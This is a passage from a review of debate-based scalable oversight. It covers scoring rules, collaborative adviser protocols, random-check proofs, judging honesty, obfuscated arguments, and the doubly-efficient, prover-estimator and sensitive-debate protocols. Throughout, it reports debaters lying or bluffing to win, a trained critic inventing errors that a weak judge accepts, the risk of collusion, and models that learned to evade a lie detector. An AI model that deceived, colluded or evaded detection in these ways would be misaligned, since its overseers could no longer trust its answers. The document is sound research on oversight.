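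Barnes and Christiano instead use a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. The logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used for their leaderboard is one such rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the claim is true, the dishonest debater scores only about 0.03 points more, because 99.99% is barely more than 98%. If it is false, the honest debater scores about 7.6 points more, because it gave that outcome a 2% chance, 200 times the dishonest debater's 0.01%. On average, the honest debater scores higher by 0.98 × (−0.03) + 0.02 × 7.6, or about 0.12 points per claim.

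Claims may also depend on one another. Suppose an opponent's case requires both A and B, and the honest debater knows that they cannot both be true but does not know which is false. If it gives each a 50% chance separately, it leaves out the conflict between them. The rules therefore let it assume that the opponent's earlier answers are true when it judges later ones. It can then give A a 50% chance, and B a 0% chance if A is true.

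A scoring rule needs an outcome to score against. If that outcome is the judge's opinion, debaters learn to predict that opinion, including the judge's mistakes.

### Letting the advisers settle it

Participants who cooperate can also narrow a dispute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two debaters with advisers who both try to find the right answer. In each turn, the advisers look for the crux, the disputed premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns, and the judge reads the exchange.

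The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that two AI models had answered independently, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The judges were weaker models that answered about 20% of the questions correctly on their own.

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both advisers | 57.0% |
| Collaborative disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

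Collaboration beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, advisers and question set. A judge who guessed at random between the two proposed answers would have scored 50%, so debate did not help these judges choose.

But the judge did very little in the collaborative version. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Before discussion, the more accurate adviser in each pair had been right 64.6% of the time on average. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that models can correct each other, and only weak evidence that a poor judge can decide a narrow point. When both advisers settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost always followed them. On the hardest questions, with one pair of advisers, judges scored about 57% with independent arguments and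 about 38% with collaboration. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

The method also assumes that the advisers reason in good faith, and the researchers did not use it for training. A developer who trained two systems by rewarding them for agreeing would face the collusion that Irving and colleagues wanted to prevent by having debaters oppose each other.

### How many checks are enough?

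Judges make mistakes even on narrow points. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calculates how far a series of small checks can be trusted when a fallible person carries them out, with no opponent to choose them.

In its main example, an AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for instance that Lee's keynote and Lee's panel must not overlap, then draws requirements at random and checks each against the records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails, and accepts it only after enough checks have passed that a false claim would probably have been caught.

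With *J* requirements, a random draw finds a conflict with probability at least 1/*J*, so a false claim passes a perfectly executed check with probability at most *q* = 1 − 1/*J*. If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least *c*, the limit becomes 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). For 100 requirements and an organiser who is 90% reliable, the limit is 0.991 per check. The organiser then needs 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%.

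Further checks also make it more likely that a true claim will be rejected, because the organiser may wrongly fail a check. If the AI system always supplies the right records, a good schedule has at least a 0.9ⁿ chance of passing *n* checks. This guaranteed minimum falls below one half after seven checks and is close to zero after 332.

Small checks do better when each one catches a large share of errors. The paper compares multiplying two matrices in full with five quick tests, each of which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. The aim is to accept no more than 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of right ones. Under the paper's assumptions about human error, the five tests meet both targets, accepting at most 3.3% of wrong products and at least 91.1% of right ones. The full multiplication misses the first target, at 6.2%, but if it is half as demanding as the paper assumes,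 it meets both too. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks.

In the schedule example, an opponent who knows that Lee's sessions overlap can point to them, so the organiser needs to make only one check instead of hundreds.

The paper also includes simulations in which one AI model questioned another, without the prescribed random checks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the questioner accepted deliberately wrong answers 6% of the time, or 9% when the other model was told to be strategic. On a harder exam, the same questioner accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and 25% of the right ones. It may not have known enough to recognise which points were worth questioning.

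### Losing the context

The main drawback of judging a single claim is that its meaning may depend on context. Barnes and colleagues expected that a small piece of an argument would often be ambiguous on its own. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested an extreme version of this approach, in which each judge saw only one step.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations to undermine it. Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps. A claim passed only if every step looked sound.

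Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined their ratings. With the most favourable settings, which the researchers chose afterwards, the method passed 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. With a different setting, it passed 9 false claims and failed 12 true ones.

One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and mentioned that one of them had finished college. A reader of the whole review would have understood this, but the evidence was scattered across the text and hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. For eight of the nine false claims that passed, the judges did not notice that important evidence was missing.

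A debate need not lose this much, because a debater can explain in its own words what a quotation leaves out, while Ought's second expert could only quote the review. Under the OpenAI rules, the judge may also read earlier rounds to understand the final claim. But reading them uses part of the judge's ten minutes, and the dishonest debater wrote some of that text.

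## The case for judging whether the debaters are honest

A judge who rules on a single claim may miss the context that gives the claim its meaning. Looking for dishonesty lets the judge consider the whole debate without having to decide which side has the stronger case. Barnes and colleagues thought this could be a much easier task. Weighing two full arguments requires some understanding of the subject, but one contradiction may be enough to expose a lie.

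In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the judge had to decide whether the solver's final answer was correct. A flaw in the solution doesn't prove the answer wrong, but it means the judge can no longer rely on the solver's working and may have to solve the problem itself. The researchers think this is significantly harder than finding one local error and removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. If the flaw were evidence of a lie, a judge deciding only whether the solver was honest could stop after finding it.

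### Presuming that one debater is honest

The rules that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues published in 2020 contain the clearest version of this standard. Under these rules, the judge must presume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. If the judge finds compelling evidence that a debater has lied or misled, that debater loses. If both debaters agree on a claim, the judge accepts it, because an honest debater would have objected if it were false.

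Accepting what both sides agree on lets judges rule on subjects they know nothing about. Irving and colleagues imagine that a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long has narrowed to four statements about mathematical objects called functors: a certain functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor; forgetful functors are unique; left adjoints are unique; therefore the first functor is unique. If both debaters accept the first three statements and one of them, Alice, rejects the fourth, the judge can tell that Alice is wrong without knowing what a functor is.

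The prime-counting game depends on the same trust. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the alignment researcher Demski doubts that a human judge should trust debaters this way. Demski would have judges assess each claim on its merits, without assuming that the debaters could justify it. Debate could then solve only problems in NP, whose answers a judge can check directly, rather than all those in PSPACE.

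Agreement between the debaters is also weaker evidence than the rule implies. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning if it concedes a false objection, but only 80% if it stakes the debate on refuting the objection. The debater does better by conceding, and the judge then treats the false objection as true. Barnes and colleagues noticed this problem and were fairly sure their guidance on concessions was wrong.

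### Why the presumption can be false and still work

Early in training both debaters may lie, so the presumption will often be false. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty can still be the best strategy, provided the judge prefers an honest debater to a dishonest one more than half the time, whatever strategy the dishonest one uses.

The invented figures below meet this condition. Each row shows how often a debater using one strategy beats each kind of opponent.

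| Debater's strategy | Against an honest opponent | Against small lies | Against big lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Small lies | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Big lies | 40% | 90% | 50% |

When both debaters lie, this judge gives the bigger liar the win 90% of the time. But a debater facing an honest opponent wins 50% of debates by being honest and 40% by lying, so two honest debaters are in equilibrium. Two liars are never in equilibrium, because at least one of them wins no more than half the debates and could win 60% by becoming honest. The argument holds whatever the 90% figure is, which is why Barnes and colleagues say the judge's behaviour towards two liars doesn't affect optimal play.

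The condition is demanding because it covers every dishonest strategy, including those nobody has thought of. If one kind of lie beats honesty more than half the time, a debater facing an honest opponent gains by telling it. Dishonest arguments that are too long to check might win that often. The reasoning also covers only where training should settle, not whether it will get there.

### Letting debaters choose their side

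Several rules in the 2018 proposal already favoured honest conduct. One, under the heading "No one is forced to lie", lets debaters choose what to argue for and allows both to give the same answer. A debater who has to defend a wrong answer can win only if the judge makes a mistake, so rewarding its wins amounts to training it to deceive. Letting debaters choose ensures that they always have an honest option. Irving and colleagues still assigned sides in their own experiment, to see whether an honest player could beat a liar.

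Debaters can lose this freedom when they answer in turn. If the first gives the best answer and the second has to give a different one, the second has no honest answer to give. Demski thought this was the normal case and that the second debater would look for a plausible lie. In the comments on Demski's post, Rohin Shah, later one of Kenton's co-authors, replied that both debaters should be honest if they answer simultaneously. However, debaters who agree may learn very little from the debate.

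Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that asking a debater to be honest achieves little when its reward depends on attacking. Their critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and it behaved the same way whether its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions or to attack every solution. In preliminary tests, allowing draws gave results no better than training without a critic. Instructing the judge is more likely to work because it changes the reward itself.

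### Punishing exposed deception

Irving and colleagues would have judges punish a debater for misleading conduct once the opponent exposes it, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. This gives a critic a reason to report a false step in a solution that reaches the right answer, a reason it lacks when the judge rules only on the answer.

In an AI debate, exposing one flaw in the opponent's case should be enough to win, because the debate follows only one line of argument. Otherwise a debater could make ten bad arguments and win on the nine that its opponent had no room to address. Judges in competitive debating do the opposite and penalise a team that leaves an argument unanswered, which rewards teams for making as many arguments as they can.

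Judges may find this rule unnatural. Suppose Bob makes an emotionally powerful point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. Under the rule, Bob should lose, but the judge may still find the powerful point convincing. The rule also needs adjusting when a debater combines several pieces of weak evidence into a strong case. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater overstated it.

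### Rewarding justified ignorance

A debater who doesn't know the answer will bluff if bluffing is the only way to win. Irving and colleagues therefore want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the admission is justified. In their holiday example, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob could defeat this claim by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

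Sometimes the debaters can test an admission of ignorance directly. Suppose they disagree about who would win from a position in a board game, and the debate has room for 100 moves. Alice says this is too few to settle it. The debaters then play, with Alice trying to delay the result and Bob trying to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was answerable, and if he doesn't, Alice has justified her admission of ignorance.

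If the reward is too generous, the best strategy is to argue that nobody can ever be certain of anything. Developers would notice that, because the debates would become useless. If the reward is too strict, a debater's opponent cannot prove that the debater should have admitted ignorance, and developers might not notice this failure.

Training without debate suggests that models respond to this kind of incentive. If a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses three points, then guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), researchers penalised wrong answers to logic puzzles by different amounts. Models that got stuck often kept going until they produced some answer when there was no penalty, but with higher penalties they began to write things like "This is too complex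 for me" and to decline. Those researchers could tell which answers were wrong, whereas in a debate the opponent has to persuade the judge that a confident answer was a guess.

### Making it cheaper to concede

In an ordinary debate, only the verdict counts, so a debater who is losing has little reason to stop lying if lying offers even a small chance of winning. Demski proposed scoring each turn separately, so that a debater would be penalized less for an honest concession than for a lie.

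After each turn, the judge assesses the new statement as if nobody will refute it. A debater who appears to decisively refute the opponent's last argument gets 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0. The points add up over the debate, which has some chance of ending after every turn.

In Demski's example, a person has found a $100 bill and asks how to spend it. The first debater suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends doughnuts for the office. This convinces the judge, so the first debater has −2 points and the second has 1. The first debater replies that a friend could take the kitten and that the person's colleagues hardly eat doughnuts. This also convinces the judge, and both scores become −1. The second debater then concedes, but it would have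 finished on 0 if it had conceded at the start.

The 2-point penalty is meant to stop debaters from lying to get the last word. Suppose a debater can make a false refutation that the judge will believe for now. There is a 10% chance that the debate ends before the opponent can respond; otherwise, the opponent will expose the lie. With a 1-point penalty, the lie earns 1 point and loses 0.9 on average, so the debater does better to lie. A 2-point penalty raises the expected loss to 1.8 points, so the debater does better to concede.

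To argue for an honest equilibrium, Demski assumes that every bad argument and every bad refutation has a refutation that the judge will accept. If both debaters have a policy of being honest and conceding when they have nothing honest to say, a debater who breaks it by lying can expect an immediate refutation. A debater who has already lied has as much reason to be honest on the next turn as one who hasn't. Neither debater needs to lie, so a developer who can detect deceptive reasoning inside the model could penalise that reasoning without disrupting the game.

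The payoffs are no longer zero-sum, because each refutation lowers one debater's payoff by more than it raises the other's. Kovařík had warned against such changes in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*. Suppose a debater sees a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should point out the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but keep quiet if confusion makes both debaters lose.

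Demski accepted that this worry applies to the new payoffs outside the honest equilibrium. A debater who expects false refutations to succeed may do best to concede early, even against a liar. Trying to expose a lie is worthwhile only if the attempt is more than twice as likely to succeed as to be defeated by a false reply. Training could also become harder, because honest debaters concede at once and get little practice at exposing lies.

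Shah replied that an ordinary zero-sum debate already favours honesty under Demski's assumptions, provided that arguments eventually end. If every dishonest argument has a refutation, and the debate is long enough to reach an honest argument that has none, the honest debater wins even if the liar keeps arguing. But if debaters can always find a false refutation that convinces the judge, honest arguments are as open to refutation as dishonest ones, and no scoring rule can distinguish them. In that case, Demski's payoffs might even help a liar who speaks first, because the second debater would concede for fear that the liar would refute an honest objection.

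Demski conceded the point and acknowledged in a note added to the post that it gave little argument for non-zero-sum scoring. Demski still hoped that false refutations, even if they always exist, would be harder to find during training than true ones. But this is close to Irving and colleagues' original claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which, if true, also benefits zero-sum debate.

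### Hidden beliefs and sincere mistakes

Supporters of judging honesty can argue that the judge doesn't need to read minds, as long as lying makes a debater more likely to lose. The judge sees only what debaters say. A debater who contradicts itself may be confused rather than lying, and one who lies consistently may leave no evidence. But the opponent may know more than the judge about whether a debater is lying. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers inside a neural network as it works. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though the opponent would still have to convince the judge.

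If too many lies go undetected, training may teach debaters to hide them. Outside debate, Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained models with rewards that penalised lies that a detector caught and favoured lies it missed. One model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in 8% of its responses, while another trained with a detector that caught 57% lied in 93%. The outcome also depended on the training method and on how closely training kept the model to its original behaviour.

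A sincere debater can still be wrong. Two copies of a model are likely to share many false beliefs, and neither will object to them. The rule about agreement makes these shared mistakes worse, because the judge has to accept whatever both debaters agree on.

In the interview with Filan, Barnes answered that debate is supposed to draw out what a model knows, not to correct its ignorance. Debate won't stop a robot from walking off a cliff if the robot doesn't know what cliffs are. But people who could learn everything a model knows could ask whether it was deceiving them or planning something they would object to. For that purpose, the model doesn't have to be right about the rest of the world. Barnes also acknowledged that debate is poor at drawing out knowledge that a model can't justify step by step, such as a rule of thumb that happened to work throughout training.

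Honesty is arguably the better standard when nobody can support the true answer. Demski asked what Plato had for lunch two days before meeting Socrates, and supposed that the true answer was fish. Shah replied that a debater with no evidence should say the question can't be answered, or offer a typical ancient Greek meal as a guess. A judge with an answer key would reward a debater who confidently said "fish".

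### Trivial slips

If any falsehood loses the debate, a debater with the right answer can lose over something trivial. Suppose each of its statements has a 2% chance of containing a slip that the opponent can present as a lie. Over 20 statements, the chance of at least one such slip is about 33%.

If the judge were told to punish anything false or misleading, opponents would have a reason to look for small mistakes. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex. These quibbles rarely won most of the judge's votes, but that judge was deciding on the final answer. A judge assessing honesty would have less reason to ignore them.

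Irving and colleagues discuss a change that could help, which is to treat each turn as the work of a separate debater with its own reward. Later debaters would then have no reason to defend an earlier one's mistake, but the judge would have to score every exchange, which may be harder than judging the whole debate.

The other change replaces the win-or-lose verdict with a score between −1 and 1. Irving and colleagues suggest this mainly to discourage a losing debater from gambling on a lie, but it would also let the judge deduct more for a serious deception than for a slip. The judge's task becomes harder, because the judge has to decide how bad each offence was.

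### When both debaters lie

The argument for an honest equilibrium compares lying with perfect honesty, which a model in training may not be capable of yet. In the table of invented win rates, a model that can tell only small lies and big lies would learn to tell big ones, because they win 90% of the time. Training would move it away from honesty, even though honesty would beat both kinds of lie.

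Barnes and colleagues raise a milder form of this problem. If the judge reliably rewards only complete honesty, a debater may earn no more by lying slightly less, so there may be no gradient towards honesty. Buhl and colleagues' worry about exploration applies here too, since a model may never try the fully honest strategy that would earn the reward.

One reply is that the worse liar will usually be caught first. Suppose two debaters speak simultaneously in each round, and the judge ends the debate at the first exposed lie. In each round, one debater has a 10% chance of being caught in a lie and the other has a 30% chance. Only the worse liar is caught in about 73% of debates, only the other debater in about 19%, and both in the remaining 8%. Lying less is therefore an advantage even when neither debater is honest. But a debater caught in a lie will argue that it was irrelevant to the question,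 and a judge strict enough to reject that excuse is also more likely to punish a trivial slip.

Kenton and colleagues started with two deceptive debaters, although their judge assessed answers, not honesty. They told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to push a deliberately weakened judge towards the wrong verdict. During training, the solver learned to ignore its instructions, and its peak accuracy roughly matched that of a solver in an ordinary debate. The researchers suspect that solving the problems was an easier way to win. The critic kept inventing errors, which training didn't discourage because the judge kept accepting them.

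## Whether an honest debater can beat a flawed argument too long to check

An honest debater usually has to show the judge where a dishonest argument goes wrong in order to beat it. A judge who rules on answers needs to see the error to know which answer to distrust. A judge who rules on claims needs someone to steer the dispute to the false claim, and a judge who rules on conduct needs to see the lie. But an honest debater may not be able to find the error even when both debaters know there is one.

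### A flaw that neither debater can find

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether it is prime. The honest debater says it isn't, runs a standard test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says it is prime, picks some number X, and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor between 2 and X and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048, which is as far as anyone needs to look.

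One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If it could always tell, it could find the factor by repeatedly splitting the range that contains it, about 1,000 times. Widely used encryption depends on nobody being able to factor such large numbers in a reasonable time. So the honest debater has to guess. If the factor is equally likely to lie on either side of each split, then after ten guesses there is only a 1 in 1,024 chance that the remaining range contains it. The debate will probably end on a single number that doesn't divide RSA-2048, and the judge will correctly rule that the dishonest debater's last claim is true.

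In the prime-counting game, Bob never had this trouble, because his unlimited computing power let him see which half was false.

If arguments stand until somebody refutes them, the debater making the false argument wins here, and changing what the judge assesses doesn't help much. A judge assessing answers has heard no specific reason to doubt the wrong one. A judge assessing claims has ruled correctly on the last claim but rewarded the wrong debater. A judge assessing conduct has seen nobody caught lying, because the dishonest debater probably believed most of the claims its opponent chose to examine. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, which may sound like bluster.

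A well-informed judge might spot the flaw in this example, because factoring is hard and so a failure to find a factor is weak evidence that none exists. The physics debates at OpenAI were more worrying. As far as the team could tell, a debater could build this kind of argument for a wrong answer to every physics question in the study, and the arguments didn't look suspicious. There seemed to be no easier way to find the flaw than to check every step.

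The team also sketched a general recipe. To defend a false conclusion F, a debater picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, the second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is not. The debater supports each claim in the same way, using new statements, and now has four claims, exactly one of which is false. Ten rounds would hide one false claim among 1,024.

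Many true conclusions need long arguments, so a judge can't simply distrust them. An expert may reach an answer through concepts and instincts that a layperson lacks, and then have to justify it with a long chain of steps that the layperson can follow. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says a mistake is very unlikely, and another who says there must be one. Suppose an honest argument and a dishonest one each have 1,000 steps, and the dishonest one contains a single false step. A judge who checks 20 random steps in each will find nothing wrong with the honest argument, and will miss the false step in the dishonest one 98% of the time. If the judge instead rejects any argument that the opponent calls flawed, debaters will learn to call every argument flawed.

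Debate can still handle an argument short enough for the debaters to read in full, because an honest debater will find the flaw. It can also handle a robust argument, whose conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong, because a random check is likely to find one of the many wrong steps behind a wrong conclusion. Later protocols rely on one of these two properties.

### Writing out the whole argument

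*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the debater to put everything in writing. "Doubly-efficient" means that the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, and the judge much less. The simplest version works like the earlier procedure for a million-step calculation, except that Alice also has to propose the solution. She writes out her whole argument for it, Bob names a step he disputes, and the judge checks only that step.

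An honest debater can win this game with little more effort than it would take to work through the argument, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the argument is. Alice can't write out the check of about 10³⁰⁸ numbers needed to rule out every factor of RSA-2048, but an honest debater can write out the primality test and the proof that it works.

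People disagree about many steps in real arguments, so another version has Alice predict how people will judge a step. In the researchers' example, Alice reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study as flawed and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree. If Bob challenges the prediction, the judge polls some raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

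This version also needs a limit on how far small errors can add up. If the chance that people answer "yes" to each question changes by at most δ, the chance that the whole procedure outputs "yes" must change by less than *K*δ, for some number *K*. The number of ratings the judge needs depends on *K*² and not on the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. With the constants in the written proof, one challenged step would take about 20 million ratings when *K* is 1. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

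The main drawback is that Alice must write the full argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI system that proposes a large change to a program and must document how and why every piece of the code works, to answer every plausible objection in advance. Recursion was originally attractive because it let a judge trust an argument nobody had written out in full, and this requirement gives that up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very capable systems may do calculations that cannot be written out at a practical length in a form humans can check. Their protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.

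### The judge's reading time

Later work suggests that the judge's time is not the main obstacle. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a question correctly.

If the answer depends on every bit of a question, the judge must read at least as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the question's length. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places next, so 20 readings can reach only about a million places. A question of a million bits therefore needs about 20 readings, and a judge who randomly chooses which bits to read still needs at least 17. The most a judge might need grows slowly with the size of the disputed calculation, and 43 bits would be enough even for a calculation of a trillion steps.

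These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to find the faulty step before the judge can check it. If the calculation is too large for him to go through, he is in the same position as the honest debater in the RSA-2048 example, even if the judge has little to read. The researchers leave open whether the judge's work would stay this small with realistic debaters. They also ask what would happen if the judge were a language model whose workings the debaters couldn't inspect.

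### Betting on claims instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate keeps recursion but no longer requires Bob to locate the error. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The current version works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, says how likely he thinks "yes" is.
2. Alice supports her answer with several smaller claims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination.
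3. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the claim they are supporting was too high, too low or about right. If she said it was wrong, she gains when his new estimates point in the direction she named, and loses when they point the other way.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the last two steps for it.
5. At the end, a human judges the last claim, which settles whether Bob's estimate for it was too high or too low.

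Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Alice falsely says in the RSA-2048 debate that the number is prime. Bob has run the primality test, so he is almost certain that she is wrong. He gives each of her two claims a 50% chance of being true and says that exactly one of them is false. To gain, Alice has to say which estimate is too low or too high, but she knows no more about this than he does, so on average she gains nothing. She also misses a small opening reward that she would probably have received for an answer Bob's first estimate supported.

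Bob could try the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose her true conclusion depends on 100 true claims. Bob denies the conclusion but gives each claim a 99% chance of being true, as if exactly one were false and he didn't know which. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains very little by correcting any of them.

The protocol therefore needs a condition called stability. If each supporting claim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a chance of at most *ρ*ε of being wrong. *ρ* is 100 for an argument that needs all 100 of its claims to be right, but it can be much lower for one that needs only a majority, as long as well over half of the claims are right.

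If Alice is honest, knows the answer to every claim she makes and has a stable argument, Bob cannot push her average reward below a fixed positive amount. A dishonest Bob eventually has to return to the truth, at the latest when the human judges the last claim. Because the stakes grow by a factor of *ρ* each round, Alice's gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob with a limited multiple of her computing power can hold her average reward down to roughly what her rate of correct answers would earn. When training reaches the kind of equilibrium the proof requires, Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly.

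Such a Bob may be hard to find. In the proof, his strategy comes from a procedure that uses the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice. The amount of computation he needs includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of claims Alice makes per round. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The protocol also assumes that Alice and Bob have similar abilities. Irving has said that if Alice were a stronger model, she might be able to use arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

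The first version of the main theorem contained an error because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the overall probability of each claim.

### Does this solve the original problem?

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plain-language account of the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) said their result did not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments after the OpenAI experiments, commented under the post. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. Barnes also found the paper's title "a bit misleading".

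Barnes objected that a developer can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is rejecting obfuscated arguments while still accepting honest ones that look the same. Prover-estimator debate rejects unstable honest arguments along with the dishonest ones. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples that had first revealed the problem.

Jacob Pfau, one of Buhl's co-authors, replied that many people who knew about obfuscated arguments should still find the result significant. They may not have realised that such arguments threaten only debate's usefulness, because a protocol can avoid rewarding them. Barnes had always seen the problem that way.

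Barnes read the original definition of stability as ruling out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The revised definition allows such an argument but gives it a high *ρ*. This may make little difference in practice, because the gap in reward between honest and dishonest answers shrinks as *ρ* grows. With *d* rounds, developers may need about *ρᵈ* debates to get a useful training signal.

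Barnes also saw reasons for hope. The method for building obfuscated arguments might fail under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know. The honest debaters at OpenAI may have used poor tactics, and might have done better using several independent lines of evidence. Barnes also hoped for a protocol that identifies arguments in which debaters would easily have found any flaw. If they found none in such an argument, its length shouldn't count against it. Mathematicians, for example, can often tell quickly whether a proposed step in a proof is right. Irving agreed that the question needs better experiments, and thought that most later studies had been too small or too limited to detect obfuscated arguments.

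Independent evidence is the best-understood source of stability. Brown-Cohen and Irving adapt an old method that builds reliable machines from unreliable parts by taking a majority vote among several copies. But ten papers that rely on the same faulty data don't provide ten independent reasons to believe their conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a judge can become overconfident when an AI system offers many pieces of evidence that only appear independent. It also expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point. For instance, if Alice misunderstands the question at the start, later evidence won't make her answer right.

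### Losing for a fragile argument

In October 2026, the three researchers who had corrected the theorem published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Under this protocol, Alice loses if her argument is too sensitive to small errors, even if every claim in it is true.

Suppose Alice has written a social science paper and defends one of its assumptions by saying that most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it. She lists 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly better than one in four, of picking a paper that doesn't support the assumption.

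Now suppose Alice lists only 50 papers. If one example were false, she would no longer have a majority, and a random check would find the false example only 2% of the time. Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain. The protocol doesn't require this, because Alice loses if he shows that the argument is too sensitive.

The general procedure at each level is:

1. Alice divides her current claim into smaller claims and says which are true.
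2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If the result is above an agreed limit, *ρ*, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, giving more weight to claims that matter more, and the debate continues with that claim.
4. At the last level, a human judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the revised notion of stability. For 66 papers out of 99 it is just under 4, and for 50 out of 99 it is 50. The calculation also gives Bob the weights he needs. If Alice's current claim is false, these weights give him at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of picking a false supporting claim.

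Over *d* levels, he therefore has at least a 1 in *ρᵈ* chance of ending on a false claim the human can reject. An honest Alice always wins, so a single loss shows that she is not honest. With a *ρ* of 4 and 99 claims at every level, the work required grows as follows.

| Levels | Minimum chance that one debate exposes a false answer | Debates needed for a 95% chance | Claims at the bottom of the full argument |
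|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 11 | 99 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 191 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 | about 9.5 billion |

With five levels, about 3,000 debates replace 9.5 billion checks. But if *ρ* were 50, Bob would have only a 1 in 125,000 chance per debate, even with three levels. So the protocol is practical only if arguments are both robust and shallow.

An obfuscated argument about RSA-2048 fails for this reason. Alice's conclusion depends on every one of about 10³⁰⁸ claims about possible factors, and however she groups them, she has to exceed the limit on either sensitivity or levels. But an honest mathematical proof that needs every one of its thousands of steps may fail too. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having a computer check mathematical claims in a language such as Lean and using debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

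The arithmetic also assumes that the human's ruling on the last claim is always right. If people wrongly rejected one true claim in 1,000, at random, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least once over 3,067 debates. Developers could ask several people about each claim or allow for a few losses, but neither would correct a mistake that most people share.

### What the new guarantees add

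Prover-estimator debate is guaranteed to give correct answers only at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. For every dishonest Alice there is some Bob who can beat her, but he may have to adapt to her way of arguing. The researchers therefore recommend several training updates to Bob for each update to Alice. If Bob falls behind, training may reward Alice for a dishonest argument that a better-prepared opponent would have defeated.

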